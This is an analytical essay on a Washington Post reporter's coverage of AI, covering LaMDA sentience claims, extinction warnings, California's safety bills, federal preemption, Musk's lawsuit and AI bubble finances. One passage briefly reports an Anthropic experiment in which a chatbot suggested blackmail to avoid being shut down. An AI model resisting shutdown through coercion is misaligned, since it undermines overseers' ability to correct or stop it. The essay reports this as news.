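Tiku also asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it did not. Lemoine said it had told Tiku what Tiku wanted to hear, and after he coached Tiku on how to phrase things, the conversation flowed. His explanation weakens his own case, because a language model continues the text it is given. The right questions can lead it to talk like a person or like a robot, and neither is good evidence of an inner life.

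De Vynck used Lemoine in two quite different ways. In March 2023, De Vynck and Tiku cited him on Google's early plans for LaMDA. Lemoine said the main candidates for using it had been search and the company's voice assistant. He had spent most of his seven years at Google on a search product, so he was a reasonable source on this, whatever one thinks of his views on sentience. Tiku may have supplied the contact.

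Two months later, in his article on the extinction debate, De Vynck wrote that the industry had roundly dismissed Lemoine in 2022, but that his views "don't seem as out of place" a year on. In the next sentence, he described Hinton's change of mind. Putting the two men together this way conflates three separate claims. Lemoine said that LaMDA had feelings, while Hinton said that newer models understood questions and that machines like them could become dangerous. A machine might understand a great deal, or be dangerous, without feeling anything, and no step in Häggström's argument requires a machine to feel.

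De Vynck was describing the industry's mood rather than endorsing Lemoine, and people in the industry had become more willing to credit AI with abilities beyond mimicry. But nobody quoted in the article said that a chatbot was sentient. Sundar Pichai spoke of signs of creativity, reasoning and planning, and the Microsoft team wrote about performance on tasks. Tiku's story from the year before contained better evidence for De Vynck's sentence. Tiku reported that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two Google leaders who rejected Lemoine's claims, had just written in *The Economist* that neural networks were striding toward consciousness.

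### The extinction statement and James Manyika

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories.

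The Post's report on the statement is probably not De Vynck's. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) has no byline, and the center's press page lists the Post's article as *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*, by Pranshu Verma (2023). The article repeats the confusion over Lemoine more plainly, describing the feared scenario as one in which the technology "grows sentient" and tries to destroy humans. It also reports that more than 350 people had signed, including 38 from DeepMind, but not Pichai or Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

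James Manyika, Google's head of "tech and society", did sign. De Vynck profiled him that August under his sole byline, and The Herald, a newspaper in Zimbabwe, where Manyika was born, reprinted the profile. Manyika's job was to explain Google's AI slogan, "bold and responsible", to politicians, academics and the press. De Vynck treated Manyika's signature as an example of technology leaders' habit of warning about AI's dangers while building ever more powerful AI.

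Manyika acknowledged that "bad things could happen." In the next paragraph, De Vynck wrote that critics said they already were. He listed a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about a real law professor, AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and chatbots, including Google's Bard, that recommended dangerous ways to lose weight. Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told him that companies were asking for regulation while quickly releasing products with little oversight. Manyika replied that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up" and that Google released products only when they were ready. De Vynck contrasted this with what he called the company's "blistering pace".

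The profile covers the tension between Google's words and its conduct well, but it covers extinction thinly. De Vynck did not report what kind of catastrophe Manyika feared or what would persuade him to slow down. De Vynck's reporting does complicate the split between present and future harms, because Manyika, who had signed a warning about extinction, was also worried about discrimination and surveillance, the usual subjects of AI ethics researchers. Manyika grew up under white minority rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and told De Vynck to think what that government could have done with facial recognition.

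### Effective altruism and the safety movement

Tiku did much of the Post's reporting on the movement behind these warnings. In 2023 she wrote about students at Stanford and other elite universities who had taken up the fight against killer AI. The article covered the donors who paid for campus groups and fellowships, according to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a summary on the effective altruists' forum.

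De Vynck returned to the subject when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He, Tiku and Verma described a clash between Altman's commercial ambitions and the safety concerns of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They also traced the board's links to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk from AI. The foundation had put $30 million into OpenAI in return for a board seat and influence over safety. Helen Toner later held that seat, and she and another director, Tasha McCauley, had worked for think tanks that the foundation supported.

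These facts help describe the directors' outlook, but they do not establish why the board acted. De Vynck and his colleagues had anonymous sources for the clash over safety. They also had a staff memo from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who wrote that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices and resulted from "a breakdown in communication". Lightcap was not on the board and had an interest in calming employees, so his memo does not settle the matter either. The reporters acknowledged that questions remained, but they framed the story as part of a larger rift between a race to dominate the market and a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control. That phrase can lead readers to see the concern as a matter of faith before they have read an argument for it.

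### From Silicon Valley to the public

The Post returned to the safety movement in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the article without a byline as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), so it is evidence of the Post's approach but not of De Vynck's. Safety groups had spent a decade courting universities, AI laboratories and governments, and were now paying online video makers to reach the general public. One video maker, Drew Spartz, had covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. His video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, after which it drew 10 million views.

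Three years earlier, De Vynck had written that many researchers and engineers rejected the alarm. The Post now wrote that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of "imminent danger" to the species, but it cited no survey for this stronger statement. The ethics researchers' complaint had also changed. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness in AI, told the paper that heavy funding of opposing camps had made AI safety a partisan cause. She said the Trump administration was pushing back against it at a time when civil rights needed more attention. Marketing specialists at the Seismic Foundation, a safety group, had found that the public still ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI.

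Some campaigners wanted a much longer delay than the pause letter had requested. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Many people saw his statement as a blunder or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, much as sceptics in De Vynck's article had suspected Microsoft of profiting from its "sparks". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the alarm spread to both parties in Washington within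 days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers. Axios wrote that estimates of extinction had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

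## What did he report about money, lobbying and government?

By the autumn of 2024, much of De Vynck's work concerned government. The media database Prowly lists eleven of his articles from that period. Six deal with regulators, the military's use of AI or a California safety bill, although two of these are versions of the same story. Earlier that year, he had reported on how the companies' money affected the universities that might have examined them independently.

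### Who can afford to study AI

In March 2024, Nix, Zakrzewski and De Vynck reported that the cost of working with AI was pushing academics out of the field. Their article, which ITPro Today reprinted under all three names, opens with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former Google employee, asking President Biden to fund a national store of computing power and data for researchers.

Meta aimed to buy 350,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole company's target against one research group's chips. A Stanford count of significant machine learning models is better evidence. Universities produced most of these models in 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 and academics produced three.

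A researcher without enough chips could join a company or work with one. Nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. Median pay for an AI research scientist at Meta had reached $335,250, and the head of the AI company Databricks said a star could be paid $20 million over four years. Those who stayed at universities often relied on companies for computing power, data or grants. Mohamed Abdalla, who has studied industry's effect on academic AI research, told the reporters that companies funded the people who remained, who were therefore "in a way hired by them".

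David Harris, a former research manager at Meta, said corporate labs might not censor results but could influence which projects researchers took on. That is plausible, but the reporters gave no example of a university study that a company had steered or stopped. They reported that nearly 40 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from a tech company, but that figure doesn't measure how much companies influenced the research. Google's spokesperson said companies and universities should develop the science together. Microsoft had given $20 million in computing credits to the national project that Li was promoting, so even this public alternative depended partly on the companies.

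Fortune (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department heads at four universities, who disagreed about whether high salaries were causing a brain drain. In July 2026 Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said in Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* that just knowing AI companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and which policies they recommend. If he is right, counts of grants and shared authorship miss some of the companies' influence, because a researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic may never have taken its money.

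### California's safety bill

Li wanted the federal government to pay for computing power. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener proposed that California build a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster was a secondary part of his bill, SB 1047, which mainly aimed to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against catastrophe.

The Washington Post's *California Lawmaker Unveils Landmark AI Bill* (2024) described a bill that would require companies to test new models for unsafe behaviour, protect them against hackers and be able to shut them down completely. The reprint lists no reporter, so De Vynck's involvement is unconfirmed. Companies would also have to tell the state how they tested their models, and the attorney general could sue if a model caused "critical harm". The article did not mention CalCompute.

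Wiener limited the bill to very large systems. His office promised in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the duties would not apply to start-ups with less potent models. The later version that Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysed covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. It also covered modified versions of those models if the further training cost more than $10 million. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harm, such as a cyberattack on essential infrastructure. No existing model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

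The Post reported that the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before, helped draft the California bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the center's political arm as one of three co-sponsors, along with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee listed technology companies and labour organisations among the supporters, and the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents.

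OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms fought the bill as it advanced. OpenAI did so a little over a year after Altman had warned Congress about AI's dangers. The opponents argued that the federal government should set safety rules, and that the bill punished developers instead of the people who misuse their systems. Anthropic gave it cautious support (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*).

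Much of this dispute was about who is best placed to prevent a disaster. Only the developer can test a model before release and protect it from theft, which favours Wiener's approach. But a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose tool, and a company that fears lawsuits over what other people do may release less.

The Post's first article included little of this argument. Its reporters expected much of Silicon Valley to object that such rules help big companies against small ones, but they quoted nobody who opposed the bill. Wiener told them the legislature could pass it by the fall, and it did, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Prowly lists De Vynck's report of the veto under a headline that calls it "a win for Big Tech" but doesn't mention the safety advocates who lost.

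Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. It also keeps CalCompute from the vetoed bill. That bill would have held large companies liable for harm (Bloomberg Government, *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies*, 2025), whereas the new law relies mainly on disclosure. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Fortune (2025) that the law set a precedent for 50 different sets of state rules, which start-ups could not afford to follow.

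### Trump's order against state laws

Companies had been making McCune's argument for some time. In February 2024 BSA, a trade group that includes Microsoft and IBM, counted 407 AI bills in 44 states, up from 191 the previous September. Its senior vice president, Craig Albright, told the Post that a strong national law would bring clarity. According to the article, the spread of state bills could lead the industry to press Congress for such a law.

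President Trump was quicker to help the industry. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) called it a win for technology leaders who had wanted the federal government to override state rules.

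The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers "onerous". States with such laws would lose access to some of the money in a $42.45 billion programme for high-speed internet, according to TechInformed. They would lose only the remaining "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building the networks. Other federal agencies must consider whether to withhold discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce conflicting laws, which could cost a state more, depending on what each agency decides.

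The order also calls for proposing to Congress a national framework that would override state laws, Axios reported. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress blocks them, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explained, and the order exempts child safety protections from the effort to override them. States were still putting AI laws into effect in early 2026, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. The threat of losing federal money may still discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

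### Musk's case against OpenAI

A leadership fight at OpenAI in November 2023 raised the question of whether a company can police itself. The board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within a week. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma presented the affair as a clash between commercial ambition and safety.

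Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, took a version of that dispute to court. He dropped his first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. In November, De Vynck reported that Musk was extending the new suit to Microsoft, in an article Prowly lists as *Musk expands legal assault on OpenAI to also target Microsoft*. Musk's central complaint, according to the summary beneath the headline, was that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission of helping humanity.

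The amended suit added federal antitrust claims, according to Reuters' *Musk expands lawsuit against OpenAI, adding Microsoft and antitrust claims* (2024). Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft exchanged "competitively sensitive information" and pressed investors not to fund rivals, including Musk's company, xAI. They also accused Altman of self-dealing.

OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted "absolute control" before he left, and it released emails suggesting that he had tried to merge it with his car company, Tesla. Fortune India reported that OpenAI called the case a publicity stunt meant to harass a competitor. Musk stands to gain if a court weakens OpenAI, but the emails are more relevant to his claim that OpenAI betrayed its mission, because his objection to commercial control is less convincing if he favoured a merger with Tesla.

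By April 2026, the case was weeks from trial, with more than $100 billion at stake. OpenAI accused Musk of a "legal ambush" for changing what he wanted from the court, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

### Hype and profit in 2024

Sums of that size rest on the assumption that AI will make a lot of money. In April 2024, De Vynck (2024) reported growing evidence that "the hype machine is slowing down". The full article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, begins with Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up that had raised $1.3 billion the previous June. Less than a year later, two of its founders had left for Microsoft, which also obtained the rights to use Inflection's technology.

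He mainly reported that few companies were making a profit from AI, because building and running the models cost so much. Microsoft said 1.3 million people used its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but would not say whether its AI tools covered their costs. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots had three million entries, and the company had not said whether it had paid any of their makers. Venture funding for AI companies still rose 25 percent from the previous quarter, to $25.87 billion.

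De Vynck also listed things that might stop AI from improving, including shortages of training data and electricity. Nearly all the people he quoted about the AI business expected growth anyway. John Yue, whose start-up helps companies find AI chips, thought people might not notice changes in their own lives for at least three to five years. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and business at the University of Pennsylvania, said the pace of new technology "hasn't really stopped".

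Mollick's judgment has proved more accurate than the suggestion of a plateau. Yue was too cautious, since AI was widely used less than three years later. De Vynck's remark that drastic warnings about extinction had "mostly disappeared" was reasonable that spring, but they were common again by September 2026.

### Wall Street's fear of a bubble

Three months later the Post reported that a growing group of analysts and investors feared a financial bubble. The article explains their doubts in more detail than the April article and includes figures. The reprints in NZ Herald and IBJ carry no byline, so it is unclear whether De Vynck wrote it.

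Jim Covello, head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, said AI was "nowhere near where it needs to be in order to be useful". He also thought betting against AI shares was dangerous because the reckoning might not come that year or the next, according to a Bloomberg News article that Advisor Perspectives (2024) republished.

The Post presented a forecast by the bank Barclays of increases in AI spending and revenue as a forecast of totals. It wrote that Wall Street expected the big technology companies to spend about $60 billion a year on developing AI models by 2026 and earn only $20 billion a year from AI. But the same article said Google alone was already investing $12 billion a quarter, or $48 billion a year. According to a description of the forecast quoted in the Property Chronicle, the $60 billion and $20 billion were both "incremental", meaning additional spending on AI and additional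 revenue from cloud computing, the business of renting out computers.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, calculated that the AI industry needed about $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its investment. He started with expected annual sales of $150 billion for Nvidia's data center chips. He doubled that to include buildings, power and other data center costs, then doubled it again to give the businesses using the chips a 50 percent gross margin.

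Google's Sundar Pichai told analysts that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much, and that the company could put spare data centers to other uses. The investor Vinod Khosla said people might well lose money in a bubble while the technology kept growing, as internet traffic had after the dot-com crash. If Khosla is right, AI's success with users is not enough by itself to refute Covello.

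### The figures in late 2026

Demand has grown since then. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Fortune reported in December 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent income projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Customers do not pay that much for something useless, so Covello's judgment of the technology has proved wrong.

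His doubt about returns still stands. Nvidia's revenue shows how much its customers are spending, which is what worried Wall Street, but not whether they profit from it. Data centers supplied about 93 percent of Nvidia's sales, or roughly $430 billion at an annual rate. By Cahn's method, the industry would now need about $1.7 trillion a year in revenue. OpenAI's revenue is about 3 percent of that, though many other companies sell AI too. Brian Kersmanc, a portfolio manager at the investment firm GQG, goes further, arguing in Morningstar's *GQG* that strong chip orders may be the clearest sign of a bubble, because bubbles often begin with real demand.

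OpenAI still spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A young company can justify such losses if its revenue keeps growing faster than its costs. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, but the *Journal* found that its annualised revenue had barely changed in two months.

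Alphabet can pay for more of its expansion from other businesses, but its investors have also become nervous, and in July 2026 they were asking the question that analysts had put to Pichai two years before. That month, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for the year to as much as $205 billion, more than four times its 2024 pace. Its cloud revenue had grown 82 percent, but its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. Its shares fell more than 7 percent in a day, Fortune (2026) reported.

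Goldman's own researchers have not settled whether the boom is a bubble. Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared it with the late 1990s, when four warning signs preceded the crash: unusually high investment, falling profit margins, rising corporate debt and a widening national deficit in trade and income. Goldman Sachs reported that these were largely absent in late 2025 and that only investment had changed much since, passing its 1990s peak as a share of the economy. In August 2026 the bank's chief global equity strategist, Peter Oppenheimer, wrote that valuations did not appear to be in a bubble but earnings might be, according to Fortune (2026). Share prices can look reasonable beside current profits and still be too high if those profits are temporary. Nvidia's current profits, for example, depend on companies like Alphabet continuing to buy chips at this rate.
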